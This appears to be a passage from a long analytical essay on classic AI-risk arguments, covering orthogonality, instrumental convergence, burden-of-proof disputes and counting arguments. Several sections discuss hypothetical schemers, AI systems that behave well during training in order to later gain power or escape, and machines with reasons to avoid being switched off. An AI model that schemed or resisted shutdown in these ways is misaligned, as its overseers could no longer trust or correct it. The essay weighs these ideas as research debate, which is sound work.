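Doubts about informal arguments in a young field apply to arguments for safety as well as arguments for doom, but they pull people back towards whatever they would have thought otherwise, and people disagree about what that should be. Suppose someone would put the probability of catastrophe at b without a particular argument and at q if the argument were sound, and gives the argument a probability w of being sound. Their overall estimate is then wq + (1 − w)b. In an invented example, one person gives a weight of 0.25 to an argument that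 implies a 95 percent chance of doom, and another gives the same weight to an argument that implies a 1 percent chance. If both start from b = 20 percent, they end up at about 39 and 15 percent, and neither is very confident. If both start from b = 1 percent, they end up at about 25 and 1 percent. The second person is still very confident of safety, despite discounting the argument for it just as heavily.

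In a 2020 exchange with the writer Wei Dai, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a way to tell a promising early concept from a useless one. He imagined asking someone from a thousand years ago about the future. That person might say that the most important task was to make progress on "metatheology", or that the corruption of honor threatened humanity's existence, and these claims would have seemed deep at the time. Ngo asked how today's claims about "metaphilosophy", one of Wei Dai's interests, were any different. He answered that people now need to describe their concepts so clearly that a medieval thinker who described metatheology equally clearly would have noticed that it did not make sense. He acknowledged that this standard might be too high.

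Some early AI concepts, such as instrumental convergence, do reasonably well on this test. Anyone can follow why a machine that is switched off cannot finish counting sand. "Optimization power" and "general intelligence" do worse. Darwin's idea of inheritance would probably have passed, since he could point to what he meant even though he could not explain it. Poe's idea of a machine would also have passed, which is a reason not to rely on the test too heavily. It can expose an empty concept, but a clear concept may still be the wrong one.

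### Whether the label still fits

Shimi has offered a practical sign that alignment lacks a paradigm. A trained reader of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, can see where a new paper fits without knowing who wrote it, but a reader of alignment research tends to look first at the author's name, because it shows which school the work belongs to. This division into schools sounds much like Kuhn's description of the electricians. Shimi also warned against rushing to adopt a single paradigm, because that could lock in the wrong definition of the problem. Yet paradigms take decades to develop at best and centuries at worst, and advanced AI may arrive sooner.

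Other researchers think the label was never very good. One complains that Kuhn's ideas have little clear empirical support beyond his own case studies, and that he was mainly describing fields like physics, where people may disagree even about what counts as an explanation. Alignment researchers mostly agree that they want a machine that is good for humanity, but disagree about how to get it. Kuhn's own text gives this complaint some support. When he links the arrival of a paradigm to the founding of journals and specialist societies, he makes an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a need outside science.

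The same critic thinks the label fits interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems, better than it fits alignment, because interpretability researchers have had real systems to examine. Fischer argues that a theory's promise depends on the promise of the experiments that could test it, and for most of the years from 2000 to 2014 there were hardly any to run. Once researchers can train a system, give it a chance to misbehave and see what it does, a writer who still relies on thought experiments alone needs a better reason than the youth of the field.

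## Whether the arguments were meant only to shift the burden of proof

Some defenders say that critics have misunderstood what the early writers were trying to do. On their account, Bostrom and the others never set out to show that a catastrophe was likely. The defense has five steps:

1. Many people assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave well.
2. The early writers gave good reasons to think that intelligence does not guarantee good behavior.
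3. So anyone who expects such a machine to behave well has to give some other reason.
4. The early writers claimed nothing beyond this.
5. So it is unfair to complain that they failed to show that a catastrophe is likely.

Step 4 is a claim about what particular people wrote, and it is true of some of them. It matters because shifting the burden of proof requires much less than making a forecast. The assumption in step 1 covers every highly intelligent machine, so one possible exception refutes it. A forecast of catastrophe also needs line 5 of the original argument, and possible exceptions cannot establish that line.

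### Armstrong's two versions

The clearest support for the defense comes from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2012 he posted a draft, *General purpose intelligence*, on the forum LessWrong for comments. In a note at the top, he explained that he was writing mainly for philosophers and arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. He wrote that the paper would succeed if it made people with that instinct offer "positive arguments, rather than just assuming it as the default position".

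Armstrong argued by showing how much an opponent has to believe. Suppose there is some goal G that no highly intelligent agent could have. Then a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with goal G would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce such a machine either. Armstrong thought these were extraordinarily strong claims.

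He then turned to machines that people might really build, where the opposing view is "convergence", the idea that every superintelligence of human design would end up with one of a small set of goals. For that to be true, even designers who knew about convergence and tried to avoid it would have to fail, including immoral designers who wanted a machine with no interest in morality. Armstrong also imagined an "Oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Anyone with an Oracle could connect it to a less intelligent machine with goal G. The second machine would use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action and choose the one that served G best, so the pair would be a superintelligence with goal G.

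This is a good argument against the view that intelligence guarantees good behavior. We can infer very little from it about which goals developers will end up with, as Armstrong acknowledged in the published version, *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He told AI designers that the thesis was relevant to them mainly as "a warning" that intelligence would not be enough. He wrote that a real team would use particular methods, which would probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. Garfinkel's later point about airplane windows is similar. Armstrong added that his results did not "prove" the thesis for machines people could build, though he thought they made it more likely.

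The draft was bolder than the published paper. After listing what an opponent must believe, Armstrong wrote that "we can assume" the thesis holds in theory until somebody produces such a goal G, with strong arguments. He was asking the opponent for reasons, but he was also making his own view the new default. Another section proposed a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, on which people should treat nearly any goal as possible until they learn how developers will build these machines. He expected the thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" just before the first such machines were built, because by then people would know which goals were likely. The published paper contains neither passage, so Armstrong moved towards the modest reading as he revised.

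One claim in both versions, that convergence is "very unlikely", does go beyond shifting the burden of proof. A commenter on the draft challenged it, suggesting that a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself past a certain point, and that this ability might lead every machine that has it to adopt the same goal. Armstrong answered that nobody knew enough to call this likely, and that he was trying to show it was very unlikely, not impossible. The commenter's opinion hardly changed. The paper had met the standard in Armstrong's opening note, since someone was now offering a positive argument for convergence, but with this reader it had not met the standard in his reply. Line 5 would still be unsupported even if convergence were completely refuted.

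Step 1 of the defense is true of at least some people who had thought about the subject. Armstrong named András Kornai as an opponent. Kornai had taken the philosopher Alan Gewirth's work as a starting point for thinking about AI morality. Gewirth argued that all agents must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong also cited another opponent, Mark Waser, who had argued that AI systems starting from certain mild constraints would drift towards particular moralities.

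Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is even more explicit about how little the thesis claims. Arbital was a website for explaining technical ideas, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI. The thesis is that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal, which leaves open what any researcher will want to build or manage to build. It matters for policy because of two further claims: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that it is possible to try and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. Popular accounts usually leave out the first claim, which is good news.

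Arbital also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Suppose aliens offered to pay humanity a fortune for every paperclip it made. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many. According to the weak form, an agent could therefore pursue paperclips for their own sake. According to the strong form, this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, because its thinking is no harder than the problem of making paperclips. The strong form rules out one reason for optimism, that machines with odd goals would be too defective to be dangerous, but it doesn't establish how often developers would produce such machines.

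One supporting argument on the page is based on the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so a claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. Arbital concedes that this works equally well for any property. The argument makes "no mind could be reliably kind" look just as rash as "no mind could want paperclips".

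### What Omohundro and Bostrom concluded

Omohundro wrote his 2008 paper for people trying to build general AI. He began by arguing against a different default assumption, that a machine with a harmless goal will be harmless. But he also predicted that his "drives" would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". That exception could turn out to cover the systems of every competent developer.

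Bostrom's position grew stronger over time. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), he assumed that designers would specify a superintelligence's original motivations, and said it was "crucial" for those to be friendly to humans, since the machine might become unstoppable. He was advising designers and did not forecast whether they would follow the advice. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), written for philosophers of mind and AI, he presented orthogonality as a claim about what "could be combined", and wrote that it and instrumental convergence together point to "some potential dangers". This is mostly consistent with step 4. But he added that simple goals such as making paperclips would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That is a claim about what developers are likely to achieve, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

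*Superintelligence* (2014) was for a much wider audience. Its preface fits the defense well, because Bostrom seems to be trying to shift the burden of proof. He warned that many of his points were probably wrong, but said he thought the alternatives were worse, including the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore superintelligence for the time being.

Bostrom went further in the eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?". He combined orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the idea that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. He used these to outline an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and said that humanity could easily become extinct. He admitted that the argument had "loose ends", including whether a project could shape the machine's final values, so he had seen the gap at line 5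 of the original argument. Most of the rest of the chapter describes ways in which attempts to fill that gap might fail, for example because a machine behaves well only while it is weak, but Bostrom did not estimate how often they would fail.

"A plausible default outcome" is a stronger claim than "nobody has shown that this is safe" and a weaker one than "this will probably happen". "Default" could mean what happens if nobody makes a special effort, or what will happen given the efforts people will actually make. Roofs leak by default in the first sense, but most roofs do not leak, because people maintain them. Many readers took Bostrom to mean the second, but if he meant the first, his conclusion is fairly modest and the defense is nearly right about him.

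Later writers have often stated the conclusion more strongly than Bostrom did. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) kept the word "plausible" when he reconstructed the argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, but Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, quotes the conclusion as a claim about "the default outcome", without "plausible". Quillette (2024), in a summary published ten years after the book, calls the default outcome "(very likely) doom". The same summary explains "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them, which turns a claim that two things can vary separately into a claim that they conflict.

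### Yudkowsky's stronger claims

Yudkowsky's work is the hardest to classify, because he sometimes made the modest argument unusually well. His 2008 chapter on global risk describes the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, in which someone reasons that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to build them. Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to pessimists who say that we should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity, and to optimists who say that we should hurry because it could cure diseases. He asked both groups to explain why AI would do what they said it could.

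A year later, in *Value Is Fragile*, he wrote that any future not shaped by a goal system with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He was addressing people who already accepted that a machine might have strange goals but expected the result to be interesting anyway. His claim is conditional, since he did not say there how likely people were to pass their values on successfully. But it covers every future in which they fail, and an essay making such a strong claim cannot reasonably count as a request for someone else's reasons.

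A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky wrote that orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in capability together show that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to be solved, because advanced AI "is not automatically nice" and "by default does things we regard as harmful". The commenter objected that the problem could still be easy, and that developers could solve it because they don't want to die. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence, which the first commenter had not seen, begins a separate list of reasons why the problem might be hard.

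The correction clears Yudkowsky of the mistake of thinking that the three theses alone showed the problem to be difficult. It also counts against the defense, because he went on to argue that the problem is hard, which is more than shifting the burden of proof. By 2023 he was writing in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die.

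### The charge of equivocation

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes these shifts as a motte and bailey, in which someone makes an ambitious claim (the bailey), defends a much safer one (the motte) when challenged, and then goes back to the ambitious one. The terms come from medieval castles, where people wanted to live in the bailey, an open yard, but retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, when attacked.

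Bostrom's safe claim is about which combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible. A more ambitious claim is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI, so caution is wise. The most ambitious is that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's motivation from its intelligence, so a superintelligence is almost certain to be incompatible with human life. The post objects that arguments for the safe claim have "virtually no bearing" on how likely an unfriendly AI is.

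The post blames the language of the original papers and does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. "Orthogonal" sounds like the statistical term "uncorrelated". Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" could mean that intelligence rules out very few goals, or that it leaves all goals about equally likely. The post omits further evidence for this complaint. The first sentence of Armstrong's abstract, in both the draft and the published paper, describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other". A few paragraphs later, the thesis is presented as a claim about which combinations of the two are possible.

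The evidence about how readers understood the thesis is poor. In one small poll, 14 of 16 people said it implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, but they might have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose the reading about theoretical possibility, but by then someone had commented that the statistical reading was clearly false. The post's guess is that 20 to 80 percent of effective altruists who knew the thesis had the strong version in mind. Its examples from published writing are better evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario associated with *Superintelligence*, wrote that the machine's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's.

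The best reply came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is pessimistic about AI risk. He agreed that the safe claim is the real orthogonality thesis and that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument, but he denied that experts make it. In his experience, the well-known presentations of the case for AI safety always include something else, such as instrumental convergence, arms races between developers, or the tendency of a measure to stop working once a system optimizes for it. He also said that his pessimism did not depend on assuming that programmers pick goals at random. Combining a weak premise with others is not equivocation, just as a prosecutor can prove that the suspect had a key without claiming that this alone proves the burglary.

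I think Byrnes is right about the experts, but his reply leaves a good deal of the charge standing.

The worry in the post was about non-experts, who decide where to donate and which careers to pursue. One commenter had believed until then that the orthogonality thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned, and another had never thought about the difference between possibility and likelihood. Such confusion can arise without any single author equivocating, if one person defends the weak claim carefully, another repeats it loosely, and a third bases a decision on the strong one. Garfinkel described the same process in remarking that many presentations treated the theses as nearly sufficient.

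### What insiders already knew

In the question thread after Garfinkel's interview, Wei Dai objected to the suggestion that nobody had noticed the problems until then. He had written about several of them on LessWrong, and he linked to four examples. He was pessimistic about AI, but the classic arguments did not fully capture his reasons. Garfinkel replied that he had not meant to imply that nobody had noticed the problems earlier. The 2012 comments on Armstrong's draft support Wei Dai, since readers were already questioning how unlikely convergence was.

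His protest makes the defense more plausible, because if insiders knew the theses were incomplete, they may well have used them only to dispel a bad assumption. But it also means that some people were confident for reasons that do not appear in the best-known texts.

Garfinkel remembered a period a few years before 2020 when people wondered whether to encourage anyone to start a doctorate in machine learning, because advanced AI might arrive before they finished. Another participant could not recall anyone seriously suggesting this. A third had heard it, and thought that views might have differed between California and Europe. Garfinkel also thought that people had often underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic prominent members of the community were. If so, the strong conclusion spread partly because people overestimated how strongly those members believed it.

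### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the strong conclusion. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they are not exaggerating. They support line 5 by arguing that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and that training a system to behave in a certain way does not reliably make it want the corresponding thing. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, only for humans to invent sweeteners with no calories. Whatever the quality of these reasons, Yudkowsky and Soares make the ambitious claim without equivocation and try to support it.

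Some of the book's defenders have nevertheless described its purpose more modestly. In an online argument about a skeptical review, one said that the point was arguably to convince people to take the risk seriously, and that the authors probably did not expect readers to conclude that the title was clearly true. The book was a short introduction for the general public, and on this view a non-expert who became as pessimistic as its authors after reading it would be making a mistake. A critic asked why, in that case, the authors had chosen that title.

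The two also disagreed about what an unconvincing book shows. The defender said that a lack of proof is a fact about the evidence, not a reason to think the thesis false. The critic answered that if leading experts write a whole book and their best evidence is weak, that should count against them. Both can be right, depending on how much evidence we should expect if the thesis is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially gives the thesis a 20 percent chance of being true. If such a book would contain convincing evidence 60 percent of the time when the thesis is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, a reader who finds none should drop to about 11 percent. If the figures are 25 and 20 percent, the reader should drop only to about 19 percent. So the defender could reasonably say that weak evidence barely matters for a danger that is hard to demonstrate in advance.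 This defense is harder to make for authors who believe they already have enough evidence to be confident.

The defense is accurate for Armstrong's published paper, apart from his claim about convergence, and for Arbital's page. It is mostly accurate for Bostrom's 2012 paper. It fits the preface of *Superintelligence* better than the eighth chapter, where Bostrom argued for a conclusion about what might plausibly happen. It does not fit *Value Is Fragile* or the 2025 book, and it fits only part of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and his reply to Caplan. Where the defense succeeds, the text is only a request for optimists' reasons, so it cannot also be a source for line 6 of the original argument, the claim that a catastrophe is probable.

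## Who should bear the burden of proof

Armstrong wanted reasons from people who expect a superintelligent machine to behave well, and critics of the early arguments want the same from people who expect a disaster. Each side puts the burden of proof on the other, but they often mean different things by "burden of proof".

### Three burdens

In a debate, the burden of proof determines who has to speak next. Anyone who makes a claim should support it when asked, and once they have given a decent reason, their opponent should answer it. The burden moves back and forth during an argument and can easily fall on the person who is right.

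People also use "burden of proof" to mean that a claim is improbable before anyone has argued for it. Raising a claim's probability from 1 percent to 50 percent takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A report of a wolf in a city park therefore needs better evidence than a report of a dog.

A burden of proof can also fall on whoever wants to act. Prosecutors have to prove guilt before a court can punish anyone, even if most of the people they charge are guilty. Legislators chose this rule because they thought it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one, so the rule is not evidence of how many defendants are guilty.

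People in these disputes often switch between these meanings. On a forum for effective altruists, one commenter wrote that advocates of AI must show that their plans have acceptable risks over the next 10 to 100 years, and that skeptics do not have to prove the plans unsafe. That is a rule about action. The reply was "Exactly, the burden of proof lies with those who make the claim", which is a rule for debates. But people who warn about AI are also making a claim, so the second rule puts a burden on the skeptics whom the first commenter wanted to excuse.

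The slide also happens in the other direction. A manager of safety-critical software who found *Superintelligence* hand-wavy appealed to the futurist Max More's "proactionary principle", which puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictive measures. His opponent pointed out that people worried about AI were mostly asking for a few bright researchers to start work on the problem, not for restrictions. The manager still said he would remain unconvinced forever without "actual proof". But the proactionary principle is a rule about when to restrict a technology, so it gives him no reason to think the technology is safe.

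### The distant planet

The most vivid argument for putting the burden of proof on optimists comes from a commenter debating Ngo under the forum post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. The commenter asked readers to imagine that the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way has a map that looks just like Earth's. Nobody has seen that planet, but we can be very confident that its map looks different. Planets do not get their coastlines by random selection from all possible maps, and the one Earth-sized planet we know well, Earth itself, has exactly the map in question, but neither fact should change our confidence much.

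The commenter thought that AI goals were in a similar position, though perhaps a less extreme one:

1. A superintelligent machine could have any of a vast number of goals.
2. Only a very small region of these goals is acceptable to people.
3. People know too little about how the machine will get its goals to expect it to land in that region.
4. So the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that AI will be fine by default.

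Line 3 is about probability, but line 4 could refer to any of the three burdens. The argument best supports the reading that a good outcome is improbable until someone gives a reason to expect it.

For line 2, the commenter pointed out that harmless-sounding goals, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and doing nothing else, tend to go wrong when someone works through the details. The commenter conceded that later research had made limited goals look less impossible to achieve, and that people had rightly begun to question the picture of a machine as a rational agent with one well-defined goal.

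Ngo replied that line 2 was circular. He accepted that unlimited, large-scale goals would give a machine reasons to seek power, but he thought nobody understood the range of goal-like behavior well enough to say that everything outside a very small region leads to disaster. He argued that the commenter could reach that conclusion only by assuming that goals are unlimited by default, and then concluding that limited goals are hard to get. He mentioned that the commenter might avoid the circularity by appealing to theorems showing that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing a single measure of value. But critics had attacked that use of the theorems, and he had seen no response to them. The commenter did not think the argument was circular, but admitted there was a good chance Ngo was right.

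Ngo seems mostly right. Even the strawberry example depends on the disputed assumption, because the goal is dangerous mainly in a machine that would do anything to ensure success.

The analogy is also weak because nobody was trying to make the distant planet look like Earth. A globe could have any of a vast number of maps printed on it, but nearly every globe in a shop shows Earth because the manufacturer copied it. Developers may be much worse at giving a machine human values than printers are at copying coastlines. If so, that difficulty is the reason to worry, and counting the possible sets of values adds little to the argument.

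In a similar exchange, from an older discussion of the orthogonality thesis, one participant said that the burden was on anyone who thinks we can infer something about a machine's goals from its superintelligence. Another answered that people have to develop such a machine over a long period, so its goals are more likely to resemble theirs than randomly chosen goals would be. This is the kind of specific reason the first participant had asked for, but it doesn't establish how close the resemblance will be.

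### The argument in odds

Suppose that N goals are acceptable and M are harmful. Let a be the average chance that development ends with any particular acceptable goal, and h the average chance that it ends with any particular harmful one. Then the odds of an acceptable goal are

(N × a) / (M × h) = (N / M) × (a / h)

Counting gives N/M. The other part, a/h, is the selection factor, which measures how strongly developers and their methods favor acceptable goals.

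If one goal in a million is acceptable, N/M is about 1 to 1,000,000. With a selection factor of a thousand, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against a good outcome, while with a factor of a hundred million they are 100 to 1 in favor. The count of goals is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which factor is closer to the truth.

Ordinary manufacturing involves selection factors far larger than a hundred million. Garfinkel's aircraft has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, which gives about 10^30 possible arrangements. The manufacturer nearly always delivers the one with every window shut, so the selection factor is larger than 10^30. The example shows that people who know how to get what they want can do so even when it is a tiny fraction of the possibilities, but not that AI developers can select goals nearly as well.

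The two parts of the formula also depend on each other. When Garfinkel adds forks to his toy railway, M goes up, but h goes down in proportion because the train is no more likely to miss its stop, so the odds do not change. A pessimist can make N/M as small as they like by listing more harmful goals that no training process would produce.

Someone who has no idea what the selection factor is should not be confident of either outcome. If they think factors of a thousand and a hundred million are equally likely, they should put the probability of a good outcome at about 50 percent. If they think the lower factor is 90 percent likely, they should put that probability at about 10 percent.

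A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, reasoned in much the same way. The commenter began with odds of 1 to 10^9999 that a random neural network with superhuman intelligence would be friendly, then suggested that the chance might be about 20 percent after initial training and perhaps 50 percent after further training. The commenter used the first numbers that came to mind to argue that almost all the work of estimating the chance is in finding out how training changes it.

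The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce little more than blobs of brain. Yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The author thought nobody knows how hard it is to create a selection process that makes "don't kill us" as common an outcome as legs. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a harsher comparison, with creationists who calculate that a working protein could never arise by chance. That calculation obviously leaves out natural selection, but evolution had billions of years in which to fail, and AI developers might not get many attempts.

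### Belrose and Pope's attack on counting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the most thorough attack on this style of reasoning. It disputes an argument that future AIs will be schemers, systems that behave well during training so that they can later gain power and pursue their own goals. The argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report, is that almost any long-term goal could give a machine a reason to scheme, whereas a machine that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

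Belrose and Pope answered with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets all 992 examples right could give any of those sums for each of the other pairs, so almost every function that fits the examples is useless on new problems. By the logic of counting, the network should have memorized the examples and learned nothing about addition, but it did well on new problems.

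Neural networks can represent the useless functions, as Belrose and Pope showed by citing an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on anything else. So bad solutions exist, often close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoids them.

They traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which people give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favor any of them. The answer then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a 50 percent chance. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses a classic example from geometry, known as Bertrand's paradox, in which a random straight line is drawn across a circle that contains a triangle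 with equal sides and its corners on the circle's edge. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disk. All three methods treat some set of possibilities as equally likely.

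In the most technical reply, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the parody was wrong to rely on counting functions rather than programs, because a learning process selects something more like a program, and many programs can compute the same function. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 bits of space. A rule for addition takes 100 bits and a table of memorized answers takes 600. The unused bits can contain anything, so there are 2^900 versions of the program with the rule and only 2^400 with the table. Counting programs therefore predicts, correctly, that the network will learn the rule.

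This defends counting arguments against the parody, but it does little to support the argument about scheming. Hubinger acknowledged that he was using an idealized model, and that nobody understands the parameters of real neural networks well enough to count them effectively. Until someone does, the conclusion will depend on what one chooses to count.

Byrnes objected that scheming differs from memorizing. A network that has memorized its examples will fail on new ones, so developers can notice the problem. A capable schemer would give the right answers throughout training whatever its real goal was, so good performance would not rule out any of those goals. This important difference limits what we can infer from the success of neural networks at addition. But Byrnes was assuming that the machine could already scheme. He agreed that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if there are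 other reasons to think scheming is unrealistic.

Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version of the argument, which treats the many ways to become a schemer as a reason to take the possibility seriously, without counting them exactly. In his example, Bob has gone to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing what Bob likes, it seems sensible to give a good deal of weight to Chinese food. Learning that Bob once chose golf when there were far more cinemas than golf courses should not change that weight much.

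The restaurant example is persuasive partly because the number of restaurants is evidence about what people eat. A city has a thousand Chinese restaurants because customers keep going to them, but the number of conceivable goals has no similar connection to what training produces. Carlsmith's other example avoids this problem. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and nothing else is known, being confident that Mortimer Snodgrass did it would be odd. Belrose and Pope did not explain how to reason in such cases without something like the principle of indifference. Carlsmith added that evidence about what training favors could quickly outweigh any count, and that he would then be happy to pay less attention to counting.

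Another critic noted that engineers had worked hard to find ways to stop networks from memorizing. Their success does not show that expecting the problem beforehand was unreasonable, and nobody has solved scheming in the same way.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems was perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their criticism of counting arguments does not support such a low figure. Rejecting an argument for scheming only returns people to the probability they started with, and they have to justify that too. Belrose and Pope also gave some positive reasons, such as a tendency of neural networks to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. These reasons may be good, but they were too undeveloped to justify odds of 999 to 1.

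### Ngo and Wei Dai

In their 2020 exchange, Ngo and Wei Dai discussed the dangers that would remain even if AI systems tried to do what their operators wanted. Wei Dai thought there were many such dangers and had written short posts about several of them. Ngo thought most arguments about the future are bad, because they rely on new concepts and can fail in many ways. He wanted people to give an argument very little weight until someone had explored its assumptions in detail, and then to increase the weight quickly if it survived. He also suspected the few well-developed arguments about AI risk made the others look better than they were.

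Wei Dai guessed that he and Ngo disagreed about the burden of proof, and Ngo accepted this. Ngo wrote that the burden is in general on whoever "proposes a mechanism by which the world might end". He described Wei Dai as claiming that AI would be more dangerous than anything else had ever been, and called this claim incredibly bold.

Wei Dai did not find the claim bold at all, because superhuman AI would be more powerful than any earlier technology, and the damage civilization can do to itself seems to grow with its power. He cited the world wars, nuclear weapons, man-made pandemics and climate change. He then imagined someone before the nuclear age who thinks nuclear weapons are unlikely to greatly increase the risk of global devastation, because that would be unprecedented and everyone would work to prevent it. The only danger this person takes seriously is that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere,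 since nobody has properly developed the other arguments, so they recommend building only bombs that cannot do that.

The nuclear analogy shows that demanding a detailed mechanism can be a mistake. People in 1930 could reasonably have feared a weapon far more powerful than any before it without being able to describe deterrence or an arms race. But the analogy doesn't establish how high the risk is. Nuclear weapons created a serious danger but have not destroyed civilization. Ngo could cite the same history to argue that people manage dangerous technologies better than pessimists expect.

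Wei Dai and Ngo drew opposite conclusions from the COVID-19 pandemic. Wei Dai thought it showed how badly societies respond to a threat, even once the threat is obvious. Ngo had become slightly more optimistic because several countries had coped well, democracies had proved capable of lockdowns, and food supplies had been more reliable than he expected.

Wei Dai also said that he worried less about the end of the world than about humanity surviving while his values, or human values, controlled only a small part of the universe. Groups have often seen the world develop in ways they thought were bad, so he did not consider this an extraordinary claim. He had a point, but the burden of proof depends heavily on how the claim is worded. The same development could be described as "everyone will die," which sounds unprecedented, or as "the future will go badly by somebody's standards," which sounds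 almost inevitable.

Wei Dai and Ngo disagreed partly about who should do the next piece of work. Wei Dai wanted to hear people's objections and then revise his posts to answer them. Ngo expected that method to take a dozen or more rounds for each argument and still leave mistakes that Ngo had not spotted, so he wanted Wei Dai to write a more thorough case first. The burden of proof is a useful idea here because readers have limited time, and it is reasonable to expect someone with thirty short arguments to develop the best one before asking others to refute it. But an argument does not become less likely to be right when its author is too busy to expand it, so the burden of proof only settles who should do the writing.

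### Uncertainty and safety

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology. He argued that people did not predict what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander's counterexample was a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not know what to expect, but they would not conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

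Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps inventions have a good record, since none of the roughly one hundred major ones since agriculture has killed everyone. He replied that in about a dozen cases one human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and the older species has always disappeared. The two comparisons put the burden of proof on opposite sides, and choosing between them takes as much argument as the original question.

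Alexander objected to counting extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and giving it a 1 percent chance, since the outcomes on such a list are not equally specific or equally likely. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or customers for uranium, and a more inventive author could lower the chance of extinction by adding to the list. This is a good objection, but it works just as well against a pessimist who lists possible goals. Alexander's own recommendation, to give a statement a 50 percent chance under total uncertainty, has a similar problem. Dividing the future into "extinction" and "no extinction" gives extinction a 50 percent chance, but adding "survival without control" as a third possibility lowers it to 33 percent.

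Alexander is right about the fallacy but not entirely fair to Cowen. A person can accept Cowen's conclusion that "we should take the plunge" without believing that everything will be fine. Cowen also argued that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together, so people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism. If this is true, it is a reason to discount vivid stories of disaster, though it leaves open by how much.

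The last version Alexander considered was a supposed rule that anything unproven has zero probability. He compared this to early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people. Nobody had done a study at that point, and there was no evidence that it could not spread either.

The defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* who said in 2025 that a lack of proof is no reason to think a claim false gave a similar example, in which someone living before the telescope was invented gives a bad argument for a strange theory about the planets. A listener who still disbelieves the theory should explain that it seemed improbable to begin with, not that nobody has proved it.

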